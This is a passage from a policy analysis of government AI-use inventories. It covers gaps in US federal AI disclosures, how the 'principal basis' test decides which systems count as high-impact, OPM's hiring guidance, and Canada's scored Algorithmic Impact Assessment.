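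### The blanks at Veterans Affairs

Some of the missing answers reflect an outdated file. In the data that Das and colleagues used, the question about potential impacts was blank for 102 deployed high-impact entries, 94 of them from Veterans Affairs. By about April 10, 2026, the department had posted a new version on its website. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that the department had filled in all nine risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or into retirement. Those uses also total 94, so the update probably dealt with all of the department's blanks.

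Das and colleagues used files dated no earlier than this update, but OMB's combined file still contained the department's old, blank answers. OMB last changed that file on April 14, and the researchers accessed it on April 25. They acknowledge the later update and point out that a reader of the combined file could not have known about it.

Their finding about missing risk answers therefore describes OMB's copy in late April, and it would be unfair to cite it as a description of the department's current disclosure. The same is probably true of Brookings' figure, published on April 15, that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information. FedScoop's account of the update mentions only the nine risk fields, so there is no sign that the department restored the lost answers about data and personal information.

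In September 2025, GAO told a congressional subcommittee that the Department of Veterans Affairs had still not acted on an earlier recommendation to update its AI inventory.

Homeland Security did not publish its own update until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that ICE had changed the status of a translation tool for immigration interviews from "pre-deployment" to "deployed" and given June 2025 as the start date. ICE had therefore used the tool for a year before the public list showed it as deployed, and January's list had wrongly described it as "pre-deployment".

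### Tools missing from the tax agency's list

Auditors can see in the file which answers are blank, but if an agency left out a whole system, they have to look elsewhere to find it, as GAO did at the IRS.

GAO learned that the IRS's Criminal Investigation unit had several AI tools for gathering online information to build criminal cases. As of June 2025, none of them was in the agency's inventory, not even on the internal list. The inventory also lacked the AI that ID.me, a contractor, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including by biometric matching. The IRS began adding ID.me's tools after GAO raised the issue in an earlier report.

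Officials responsible for the ID.me contract said they omitted the company's use of AI because they had not known about it. Criminal Investigation officials said OMB's 2024 instructions were unclear about commercial tools, and that they might also have withheld entries to avoid revealing investigative methods to people outside law enforcement. They planned to submit seven more uses under the 2025 instructions. GAO suggested putting a general description in the main inventory and the sensitive details in a separate one, which seems a reasonable way to protect investigative methods.

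The IRS was also slow to list systems it knew about. Work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats began in November 2022, but the tool did not appear in the inventory until June 2025. GAO also found problems in 62 existing entries. More than a quarter of the agency's uses had no stated benefit. One entry covered a model the IRS had built to select tax returns for research audits. Two other units were now using it to choose taxpayers for ordinary audits. GAO thought the new uses should have separate entries because they affect different taxpayers and may carry different risks. IRS officials disagreed because they considered the goals similar.

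Staff cuts made these errors harder to fix. The AI governance team lost more than three-quarters of its staff and contractors in early 2025 and stopped reviewing the quality of entries. It began accepting partial entries, some with little more than a name and a contact, because it preferred an incomplete record to none. That was probably the right choice given the cuts, but those entries don't contain enough information to judge whether a system is high-impact.

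The IRS accepted all of GAO's recommendations, including one to search its existing contracts for AI. In February 2026 it issued a new policy that expressly covers contractors' tools and sensitive law enforcement uses. The audit covers one agency, so it can't show how common such gaps are elsewhere. However, the causes GAO identified, such as contracts that don't mention AI and staff who don't realize the rules apply to them, aren't specific to tax collection.

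### Canada's register and others abroad

Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 departments and agencies. Each entry gives the system's purpose, main users, status, data sources and developer, and whether it uses the government's collections of personal information. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines every entry and reports that 86 percent of the systems were for internal use.

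The label "internal" can be misleading. The fraud model would count as internal by this standard because only investigators see the score, yet it can stop a woman's disability payment. To judge its effect, a reader would need to know how much freedom the investigators have to disregard the score, how the agency trains them and how often the model is wrong. The study found this information missing from the Canadian register, whose entries describe what the software can do but contain much less about the people who act on its output.

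Canada does not rely on the register alone, because it also requires a separate impact questionnaire for automated decisions. The register is a deliberately basic first version, which the government plans to replace by the end of 2026. Das and colleagues, who studied the American inventories, warn that the new version could overwrite the old one in the same way unless Canada keeps permanent identifiers and a record of changed fields.

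Most countries ask for even less information than the United States does. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries on 23 kinds of information. Every register named the system and the organization responsible. Only the American register had a field for appeals, and only the American and Dutch registers had one for risks.

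The United States asked for 21 of the 23 kinds of information, more than any other country, but agencies completed the fields only 55 percent of the time on average, the lowest rate in the study. Argentina's register was 100 percent complete but had only five fields. Completion rates are a bad way to rank countries because they favor short forms. Even when an agency leaves a field such as "appeal process" blank, a reporter can see the gap and ask about it.

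### Checking whether a list is complete

The most direct check is to compare the inventory with the agency's contracts. About 80 percent of the IRS's AI uses involved a contractor, yet as of May 2025 its procurement office had not reviewed its existing contracts for AI. Officials objected that contracts often describe the result the agency wants without mentioning AI. A search for "artificial intelligence" alone would miss a vendor that promises "identity proofing" or "risk scoring." GAO recommended that procurement staff and the AI team choose the search terms together and examine the results most likely to involve AI. The IRS already had AI-enabled software for searching the full text of its contracts, and had listed that software in its inventory.

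Privacy notices can help find models that staff built themselves. Federal agencies must publish a notice when they keep records that staff look up by a person's name or number, and the fraud model would need such records. Das and colleagues describe research by Emma Lurie and others that compared the AI inventory with these notices and with agencies' requests to collect information from the public. Matching them was difficult, partly because the documents describe systems at different levels of detail. A notice about benefit records might cover the data behind the model without mentioning the model itself, so a match is a reason to ask the program office what software it runs on those records.

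A third source is the agency's list of security authorizations, the approvals that federal information systems need before they operate. Staff can search it for AI tools that no program has reported, as Labor could do with its own security reviews. Checking reported tools against the list is less reliable. In 2025, agencies answered OMB's question about authorization for only 46 percent of the inventory entries that required an answer, and an authorization may cover a large case-management system in which the fraud model is only one part.

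Anyone outside government can compare this year's inventory with last year's. OMB requires agencies to keep a retired use on the list for one more year, so an entry that disappears needs an explanation. In July 2026 Homeland Security deleted its entry for AskTSA without giving a reason. The assistant had been in use since December 2024, sorting and summarizing travelers' questions to the airport security agency. It may have been renamed or merged with another tool, and a reader should check for both before concluding that the department has hidden it.

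Lists compiled by others can also help identify systems missing from an official register. Das and Guha compared Norway's national register with the 65 Norwegian entries in Public Sector Tech Watch, a separate European collection, and could match 48 of them. The other 17 may be in the register under different names or missing from it, and someone would have to ask the agencies concerned to find out.

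## Deciding which systems need full safeguards

Once an agency has listed a system, an official must decide whether it is high-impact and therefore subject to the seven minimum practices. Most disputed cases depend on whether the software's output is "a principal basis" for a decision. M-25-21 does not define that phrase, and departments have applied it very differently.

### The test, step by step

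Suppose a federal agency advertises a job and receives 600 applications. A language model scores each one from 0 to 100, and a personnel specialist reads the applications from the highest score down until she has enough good candidates. Under M-25-21, the agency has to ask four questions about this tool.

The system almost certainly counts as AI under Vought's memorandum, which covers machine learning and generative AI. No system is too simple to count, so even a statistical model with five inputs qualifies. If the agency had instead used a fixed formula, with ten points for a degree and two for each year of experience, the test would end here because the memorandum excludes human-written rules from its definition of AI.

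Agencies must presume that a use is high-impact if it falls into any of 15 listed categories. These include medical diagnosis, law enforcement's risk assessments of individuals, immigration screening, eligibility for benefits, and translation that informs an official decision. The scoring tool seems to belong in the category for the terms and conditions of federal employment, "including pre-employment screening." A use outside the list can still be high-impact if it meets the general definition.

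The test is whether the output is "a principal basis" for the decision. A decision can have more than one principal basis, so a score and an interview could both qualify. Brookings paraphrases the test as "the principal basis," which would be harder to meet.

The decision must have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on a listed interest. Any one of these four types of effect is enough. Rejecting a job applicant clearly qualifies, because access to employment is a listed interest.

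Three of the answers are easy, so the classification depends on the principal-basis question. The wording of the list makes this question even more important, because the presumption covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action." Taken literally, this means an official would have to answer the question before knowing whether the presumption applied, and a use that wasn't a principal basis would need no written explanation. But elsewhere M-25-21 describes the categories as "automatically presumed to be high-impact" and requires paperwork for exceptions. It makes more sense to apply the presumption to every use in the listed categories, since otherwise it would have almost no effect.

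M-24-10's definition also had a principal-basis test, but the memo asked agencies to identify AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes, as quoted by Brookings. A score can significantly influence a decision without being its principal basis.

### Who records a "no"

An official who exempts a use presumed to need full safeguards must send written reasons to the Chief AI Officer, who can overrule the exemption and must give the reasons to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary of each exemption and its justification, as far as the law allows, but no one has to notify affected job applicants.

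| Classification | Written record | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | Records of the seven practices | The Chief AI Officer and OMB; the public sees short answers in the inventory once the system is deployed |
| Presumed high-impact, but judged not to be | A determination with reasons | The Chief AI Officer, OMB on request, and the public in summary |
| Not high-impact | No reasons required | The public sees only the label |

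OMB now collects less information about determinations. In its *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024), it told agencies to provide information about both determinations and waivers. For 2025, OMB created a form and a 30-day deadline for reporting waivers but not determinations, even though the table of deadlines in M-25-21 lists both as items to report. Apart from the summaries that agencies must publish, the main record of determinations is now a justification column in the inventory.

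Many of the reasons in that column do not answer the question. Das and colleagues sorted them into four kinds. Some entries restated the definition, others emphasized that a person uses the output, and a few described the use as narrow or optional. Customs and Border Protection, for instance, explained that facial matching at airline check-in is "an option for travelers, not a requirement." That is relevant to consent but not to whether the match is the basis for letting a traveler through. In the remaining entries, agencies put off the decision. Several from the Department of Energy read "In development stage and impact has not been determined," which is a reason to keep the presumption in place until someone has determined the impact.

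The Department of Homeland Security relied heavily on such exceptions. Its January inventory had 51 active high-impact uses and 46 that it had presumed high-impact but judged not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The 46 included ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps immigration officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. The department judged that ELITE was not high-impact because its output is limited to standardized addresses. That may be right if officers choose whom to arrest from other records and use ELITE only to standardize the address. But if they go to whatever address it produces, an error could send them to the wrong family's home.

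### Human oversight and the weight of an output

Two statements in M-25-21 are hard to apply together. A use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight for the decision or action." But according to a footnote, AI can be part of a decision process in a category presumed to be high-impact without being high-impact itself, because its output may not be a principal basis for the decision.

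The two statements are consistent. An agency can't exempt a tool just because a person signs the decision, but it can exempt one whose output carries little weight. But M-25-21 sets no threshold for that weight and includes no worked example or method for measuring it. A later section lists AI that "merely informs" a decision among the possible sources of risk, but does not make such AI high-impact.

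For the tool that scores job applicants, there are at least three plausible readings:

| How to read "a principal basis" | Result for the scoring tool |
|---|---|
| The AI makes the decision itself | Not high-impact, because the specialist decides |
| The AI's output supplies the reasons for the decision | Depends on how the specialist reviews the files |
| The decision would often be different without the AI's output | Probably high-impact, because the ranking determines whose file she reads |

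Agencies seem to have used the first reading, which is the easiest to apply, although it is the hardest to reconcile with the sentence about human oversight. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology observed that agencies have often treated a tool as not high-impact if it doesn't directly make the decision. The problem predates M-25-21, since Just Security had already criticized Homeland Security for interpreting the 2024 standard narrowly.

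Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would prefer to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. She told FedScoop that this is much easier to determine than whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, which "can be really hard to tell." Her question would produce more consistent answers, but it would also cover a tool that corrects the spelling in a rejection letter, so agencies would need to exclude trivial uses. Canada instead scores each system with a questionnaire.

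### OPM's reading for federal hiring

OPM, which sets federal hiring policy, published the most detailed interpretation of the phrase on August 27, 2026. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* adopts something close to the second reading. If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for the decision. OPM argues that these steps "supply the decision's own justification." The official could defend the decision using the application, without mentioning the AI's score.

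OPM does not accept a signature as proof of this. It calls the inquiry "functional, not formal" and asks what in fact justified the decision. Its answers for common hiring tools depend on how officials use them:

| Use of AI | Generally not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job announcements | An official revises the draft and checks it against the governing standards | An official adopts the draft without substantive, documented review |
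| Checking résumés against minimum qualifications | An official reviews the whole application and bases the decision on it | Officials in practice approve the AI's output without reviewing the record |
| Recommending or rejecting candidates | The official's own conclusion cites evidence in the application | The official's reasons merely repeat the AI's |
| Scoring or ranking candidates | An official can trace each score to the scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and certifies it | Nobody can trace the score, or the AI is the only scorer and the official has no reviewable basis for certifying its scores |

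The Office of Personnel Management presumes that résumé screening and applicant scoring are high-impact, so an agency must document its reasons for exempting them. Other hiring law still applies after an exemption. For example, agencies must verify that an AI ranking correctly applies veterans' preference, the advantage federal law gives many former service members.

These are OPM's views. It consulted OMB, but the memo is not an official OMB determination, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

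OPM wrote the memo because it thought agencies were being too cautious. Its chief information officer, Starr, writes in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. He attributes this to incentives, because a personnel officer who tries a new tool risks being accused of misusing AI, while other offices get most of the benefit from faster hiring. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, and some applicants take other jobs instead of waiting.

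The point about incentives is persuasive, and agencies had good reason to want clearer guidance. But neither Starr nor the memo estimates how much of the 87 days AI could save, or how much time the minimum practices would add. OPM also reminds agencies that the practices do not prevent them from using a tool. An agency that wrongly calls a tool high-impact therefore only takes on the extra work of testing it, assessing it and offering an appeal. For software that many agencies share, that work might be fairly small per applicant.

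### The applicants nobody reads about

The main objection to OPM's reasoning is that a ranking affects the outcome before any official reviews it. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that "a tool can have a really significant impact on an outcome" without being subject to the safeguards. Das and colleagues make the same point about software that sorts cases by priority. A person makes each final decision, but the software has already determined which cases get a quick answer and which get close scrutiny. Agencies classified almost half of the sorting tools in the 2025 inventory as high-impact.

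In the example, the specialist might read the top 40 applications carefully and choose five people to interview. Her notes could justify all five choices without mentioning the score. But nobody has opened the other 560 applications, and the score is the only reason for passing over the person in 41st place.

Read strictly, OPM's conditions would make this tool high-impact, because no official reviewed those 560 records. But the memo also lets an official review how the AI arrived at a score "including in summary form," so the specialist might certify the whole ranking from a one-page printout. For résumé screening, it calls for enough sampling and quality assurance to support "the official's reliance" on the output, which is hard to reconcile with an independent review.

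An agency also can't easily have both the tool's full time savings and the exemption. The tool saves the specialist little time if she reads all 600 applications and reaches her own conclusion on each. Reading only the best-scoring ones would save her a great deal of time, but the score would then determine who gets considered.

OPM's argument works better for tools that don't rank applicants. In Starr's example, the AI highlights the lines of a résumé that are relevant to minimum qualifications. If an official has to open every résumé and the requirement is definite, like a nursing license, she can confirm in seconds whether the applicant meets it. The highlighting probably makes little difference to the result, though a missed line could still mislead a hurried official.

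### Evidence about how much a score matters

Agencies could check whether reviewers exercise their own judgment by measuring how often they depart from the AI's recommendations. If reviewers overturn 30 percent of them, they are evidently exercising judgment. A rate of 1 percent is harder to interpret because the tool could be accurate or the reviewers could be approving whatever it recommends.

To tell these apart, an agency could give the same 200 applications to two groups of specialists and show the scores to only one group. Suppose the group without scores disagrees with the AI about 40 applicants and the group with scores disagrees about only 6. The scores would then appear to be changing the result for about 34 people, or 17 percent, however thorough the notes in their files. If both groups disagreed about 6 applicants, OPM's view would look much stronger. OPM already requires that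 the official "would reach the same result" from the source documents, and an agency can hardly know that without such a comparison.

When software ranks applications, the agency should also mix some low-scoring ones into the specialist's pile without marking them. If she rates several of them as highly as the top candidates, the ranking is screening out qualified people. The agency can check logs of which files officials opened, and for how long, to see whether they review the files at all. Experiments on human reviewers can suggest what to expect, but each agency would need figures for its own staff and software.

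OPM's memo does not call for data on how often staff depart from a tool's output, and the inventory has no field for it. Agencies could most naturally collect this data during testing before deployment, but M-25-21 requires that testing only for high-impact uses. An agency can therefore exempt a tool on the grounds that its staff review the output independently, without ever finding out whether they do. OPM's model wording for determinations provides for reconsidering the determination if tests or audits show that the review is not working, but this depends on someone running those tests or audits.

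In January 2026, ICE began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés, much like the tool in the example. ICE, by contrast, labeled its tool high-impact, FedScoop reported, although it had not finished testing or the impact assessment before putting the tool into use. By July, ICE had retired it. An agency with a similar tool could now try to exempt it under OPM's approach by tracing each score to a scoring plan. A language model can write a convincing explanation for almost any score, so an official would need to check the points against the application rather than just read the explanation.

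### How far the work explains the shares

The 2025 federal inventory listed 445 high-impact uses, about 12 percent of all entries. The share varied widely by department. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* gives 59 percent for Veterans Affairs, 36 percent for Justice and 23 percent for Homeland Security. HHS had two high-impact uses out of nearly 450.

Some of this must reflect what the departments do. Brookings counted how many of each department's entries support law enforcement or health and medical services, two fields that feature prominently in the presumed categories. Dividing the high-impact share by the share in the relevant field gives a rough comparison:

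| Department | High-impact share | Share in the relevant field | High-impact entries per 100 in that field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 36% | Law enforcement, 54% | 67 |
| Homeland Security | 23% | Law enforcement, 36% | 64 |
| Veterans Affairs | 59% | Health, 45% | 131 |
| HHS | 0.4% | Health, 20% | 2 |

The last column is a crude measure, because agencies left the topic blank for many uses and a high-impact entry need not belong to the field shown, which is how Veterans Affairs can exceed 100. Still, Justice and Homeland Security have almost the same figure in that column, so the difference between their high-impact shares may simply reflect how much of their AI is for law enforcement.

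HHS still has far fewer high-impact uses than Veterans Affairs, with only two. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, and its high-impact uses include software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. HHS mostly funds, regulates and researches health care, so fewer of its tools would help diagnose patients. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* also reports that more than half of the department's uses were in development or pilots. Planned uses can still be high-impact, however, and both of HHS's high-impact uses were at an early stage. NASA, which had one high-impact use among 425, told FedScoop that most of its AI was still in research.

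These differences could explain a low share at HHS, but probably not one this low. HHS listed 89 health and medical uses. If even one in ten were high-impact, that field alone would have about nine. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow, told FedScoop that HHS has "a category in high-impact built for them," because the definition includes human health and safety. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

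A narrow reading of "a principal basis" isn't the main cause of HHS's low share of high-impact uses either. HHS labeled only 13 uses as presumed high-impact but judged not to be. If it had classified all 13 as high-impact, its share would still have been just 3 percent. The department put the other 430 or so straight into "not high-impact," which it did not have to justify. Many of these uses are surely harmless, but the inventory does not show how HHS decided that they fell outside the presumed categories.

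Differences in agencies' work can't explain why the same software gets inconsistent labels. Das and colleagues found two entries for PATTERN, which scores how likely federal prisoners are to reoffend. The Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. Veterans Affairs also gave different labels to two entries for Vivid ultrasound equipment, though they described identical outputs. Several agencies reported no high-impact uses, including the Small Business Administration, whose fraud model comes up again in the section on outside review.

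### Child-welfare and scholarship tools at HHS

HHS put four uses in the riskier categories of M-24-10 in 2024 but classified none of them as high-impact in 2025. Two were at the Office of Refugee Resettlement, which cares for children who enter the United States without a parent or guardian, and two were at the Health Resources and Services Administration, which awards scholarships to future nurses and other health workers.

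The first refugee office tool, built with Palantir, processes notices about children whom border officers have separated from their parents. Customs and Border Protection must send the office details about the parent and the reason for the separation, which arrive as free text and are often incomplete. The AI extracts the details and checks whether any are missing. HHS presumed this use to be high-impact but judged that it was not, explaining that the tool is "narrowly focused" on extracting data and that its output is not a principal basis for any decision.

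That argument is reasonable if staff read the original notice before they act, but weaker if they work from the extracted data. If the tool wrongly marks a notice as complete, nobody may ask for the missing information about the child's mother. The person handling the case would still have made every decision, but without knowing that information was missing. An outsider judging the exemption would need to know how often staff check the original and how many omissions the tool misses.

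The office's other tool processes "notices of concern," reports about the safety of children who have left its care. Hundreds arrived each day, and the team reviewing them was understaffed. The 2024 entry described AI that would help clear the backlog and recommend which reports to read first. The 2025 entry has a different title and describes only data extraction and checks for completeness. FedScoop could not establish whether the two entries describe the same project.

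HHS had a good reason to lower the classification if it stopped using the AI to prioritize reports, but the exemption is hard to defend if the AI still orders the queue. A report of abuse that the software puts at the bottom might wait for weeks, and that delay could matter more to the child than the reviewer's eventual decision. The office could clarify this by publishing whether staff read reports in the order they arrive.

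The scholarship tool is the clearest problem. The Health Resources and Services Administration plans to have generative AI read applicants' essays and "do the first cut at scoring." Access to education is one of the interests in the definition of high-impact AI. A scholarship is also plausibly a federal benefit, though HHS might argue that it is not a "critical" one, as the category of presumed high-impact uses requires. The score may not be a principal basis for the decision if staff read every essay again. But if low-scoring essays go no further, the AI has in effect rejected those applicants.

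HHS did not list this use as presumed high-impact, so it did not have to give a reason. The tool was still in development, which leaves time to correct the label. The same is true of the agency's other tool, which reviews documents to determine whether clinics and other sites may employ scholarship recipients. M-25-21 protects an "entity's" access to government programs as well as an individual's, so a tool that helps decide a clinic's eligibility can also be high-impact.

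The two uses that HHS did classify as high-impact differ in kind from those it did not. One would verify the identity of adults who apply to take in a child. The other, at the agency that runs Medicare, would "make the adjudication decision" in an identity check. Two entries are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with HHS reserving the label for AI that makes a decision by itself.

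### Changing the label at the deadline

An agency whose high-impact use was not ready for the April 3, 2026, deadline could review that use's classification. Removing the high-impact label ends the duty to comply and takes much less work than finishing an impact assessment.

The Department of Energy changed the labels of both its deployed high-impact uses that month, FedScoop reported. Both were Microsoft products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory: Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio, which lets customers build their own assistants. The department did not respond to a request for comment. The new label may well be more accurate, since an assistant that drafts emails is not normally a principal basis for decisions. But if a manager at Oak Ridge asked Copilot to rank job applicants, the laboratory would have to classify that use separately.

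The Environmental Protection Agency stopped classifying a records management system as high-impact in the same month. This too could be a sensible correction, because software that files documents rarely decides anything about a person. The system would be more consequential if it also chose which records to destroy or release. The agency described its review of AI uses as a standard process, but FedScoop's report gives no specific reason for this change. The agency's one remaining deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.

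The timing looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove that either agency was avoiding the safeguards, because a deadline also makes officials recheck labels chosen in a hurry. It would be easier to distinguish a correction from an evasion if agencies added a dated note explaining whether the software, the way staff use it or only the agency's interpretation had changed. M-25-21 requires a written reason only for uses in a presumed category.

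Agencies do not always explain why they lower a system's classification. In July 2026, Customs and Border Protection moved a mobile identity tool for travelers from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not." It published no justification and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. In the same update, Homeland Security did explain that it had lowered the classification of a visa database with facial recognition because officers use the database as an advanced search function and do not base decisions principally on its output. FedScoop found one system whose classification was raised, a Transportation Security Administration screening tool called Answer Engine.

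Upgrades are less common than downgrades across the government as well. Between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had moved out of the riskier categories and eight that they had moved into them. Das and colleagues, who matched more entries, counted 44 moving out. For more than half of Brookings' 32, the agency's reason was that the system's output was not the principal basis for a decision. The 32 include a machine learning system that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first.

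## How Canada scores automated decision systems

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, requires federal departments to complete a scored questionnaire for any system that assists or replaces an official's judgment, whether or not the system's output is a principal basis for the decision. The score determines the safeguards. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued the directive. Its Secretariat, roughly Canada's counterpart to OMB, maintains the questionnaire.

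### Which systems the directive covers

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to a system that contributes at any point to an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A system is in scope if it gives an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of the file, even if the officer makes the final decision.

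The guide's examples include software that estimates the probability of fraud and software that picks job applicants for interview. The fraud model and the applicant-scoring tool would therefore need an assessment in Canada, however much weight officials gave the score. The HHS tool that extracts details from notices about separated children probably would too, because it presents information to the person handling the case.

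The directive also covers many hand-coded rules, which M-25-21 excludes. Suppose fraud staff decided from experience to suspend payments to anyone who changed their details twice in one week. Software that applied this rule would be in scope because the rule is based on the staff's judgment. If a regulation set the rule, the software would probably be out of scope, like a program that only checks whether an applicant has reached a legal minimum age.

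The directive has some large gaps in coverage. It applies to about 97 institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, so models used to select tax returns for audit don't need an assessment. It also excludes national security systems, although the guide encourages departments to comply as far as they can.

Systems that a department developed or bought before April 2020 are exempt until the department significantly modifies them. This could exempt Chinook, a tool that the immigration department has used since 2018 to condense visa files for officers. According to *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), the department maintains that Chinook is an Excel-based tool rather than AI. That would not exempt it, because Canada's rules cover summaries that officers use to make decisions, whatever software produces them.

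### From 106 questions to an impact level

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Departments complete it when design begins and again before the system goes into use, and they must publish the final results. The last column below gives invented scores for a Canadian version of the fraud model.

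| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Fraud model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 33 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 31 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **98** |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. Consultations account for 10 of these, and measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy account for the other 67. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the 77 points, it deducts 15 percent from the raw impact score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level:

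| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

The fraud model scores 98 of a possible 169 points, or 58 percent, which puts it in Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, or 80.5 percent of those available, the model's score is reduced by 15 percent to 83.3. That is 49.3 percent of the maximum, so the model moves to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, or 79.2 percent, the model gets no deduction and stays in Level III.

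A department calculated the deduction the same way in a published Government of Canada assessment. It reduced a raw score of 54 to 46, which matches a 15 percent cut (45.9) rather than a subtraction of 15 points. The system was Level II with or without the deduction.

The deduction lowers a system's level only if its raw score is not far above a boundary. A Level III system can drop to Level II if its raw score is no more than about 58.8 percent, and a Level IV system can drop to Level III if its raw score is no more than about 88.2 percent.

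### What each level requires

The table follows the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the November 2024 draft of the amendments the government made in June 2025. The final wording may differ, since some clause numbers have changed.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Same as I | Also directs people to the published explanation | Same as III |
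| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation | General explanation of the system, published | See below | General explanation, plus individual reasons for a denial or regulatory action | Same as III |
| Human involvement | System may decide; staff check quality and can override it | Same as I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | Same as III |
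| Approval | Assistant deputy minister for the program | Same as I | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board |

The documents conflict on whether Level II decisions require individual explanations. Judging by its layout, the draft appears to require them from Level II up, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) lists the same text under Levels III and IV.

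At every level, departments must test for bias, monitor results, consult their lawyers and tell people how to challenge a decision. From Level II up, they must also analyze how the system might affect different groups, such as women or people with disabilities.

When the fraud model drops to Level II, it still needs the peer review and the analysis of different groups. But an official no longer has to make the final decision, so the model could stop a woman's payment by itself. The assistant deputy minister can approve the model without the deputy head, the notice does not have to point to the published explanation, and staff no longer need recurring technical training. According to the Secretariat's account of the changes, she would also lose her right to individual reasons.

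There is a case for rewarding mitigation, because it gives departments a reason to consult people early and keep better records. A well-run project also may not need the deputy head's attention. A hurried approval is a weak safeguard, so a well-tested automatic system is arguably better than an official who approves everything.

However, that argument does not justify removing the human decision. At Level III, a person must check the output for accuracy and appropriateness, not just sign off on it. A system can earn mitigation points through consultations, audit trails and privacy assessments, which do not make a wrongly stopped payment any less harmful. It also earns some points for measures the directive already requires, such as a way to challenge decisions. It would make more sense to let the deduction lower the level of approval but use the raw score to determine whether a person must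 make the decision.

### Peer review and publication

Departments complete the questionnaire themselves, so the reliability of the score depends heavily on who checks their answers. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells departments to select their own reviewers, from groups such as academics, other government bodies and contractors. Departments must publish the review or a summary before the system goes into use. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* (2024) asks reviewers whether the answers are accurate and whether any discrepancies point to a different level, so a reviewer can challenge the department's score.

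Level I systems need no peer review, so nobody outside the department has to check the answers that put them there. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model used to manage employment insurance work lists a raw score of 30, which placed the model in Level I. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum score of 126. If the department used that version, the model scored 24 percent, and three more raw points would have put it in Level II and triggered a peer review. The score may well be right, but a second opinion would be most useful when the result is this close.

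There seems to be no official count of published assessments. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists them individually, including several from the border agency and the immigration department. Even a total would not show how many departments comply, because nobody has published the number of systems that need an assessment. Canada's AI register is a poor substitute for that number, since many of the systems it lists make no administrative decisions and the directive also covers software that isn't AI.

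### The latest review and the penalties

The Secretariat must review the directive every two years. The fourth review began in the summer of 2024 and led to the amendments of June 24, 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes them as improving transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring. The questionnaire grew from 51 risk questions to 65, and from 34 mitigation questions to 41. The Secretariat's team calls the tool a work in progress (World Privacy Forum, 2024). Raw scores from different versions are not comparable. For example, a score of 54 was 43 percent of the old maximum but is 32 percent of the new one.

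The review's proposals would extend notice to Level I and require an assistant deputy minister to approve systems at Levels I and II, which previously needed no approval. Departments would have to record complaints and when staff override a system, then use those records to correct problems. The Secretariat also proposed to stop accepting publication of a system's specifications in an academic journal in place of a peer review, because a journal was unlikely to assess the ethical issues.

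Another proposal was a list of unacceptable uses, such as police action based only on a predicted probability of crime. The scoring system cannot rule out any use, because even a system that scores 100 percent can go ahead if the Treasury Board approves it.

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allowed any measure under the Financial Administration Act that the Treasury Board considered appropriate, with consequences for institutions and individual officials. It set no fixed penalty for failing to publish an assessment or for scoring a system too low. The fourth review proposed deleting the section on consequences because the broader policy on digital services already covered them, so deleting it would not necessarily weaken enforcement.

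Under a more useful proposal, the responsible assistant deputy minister would send the Secretariat a signed summary of how each system complies before the system goes into use. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview, which could finally provide a count of the systems.

### The visa triage system

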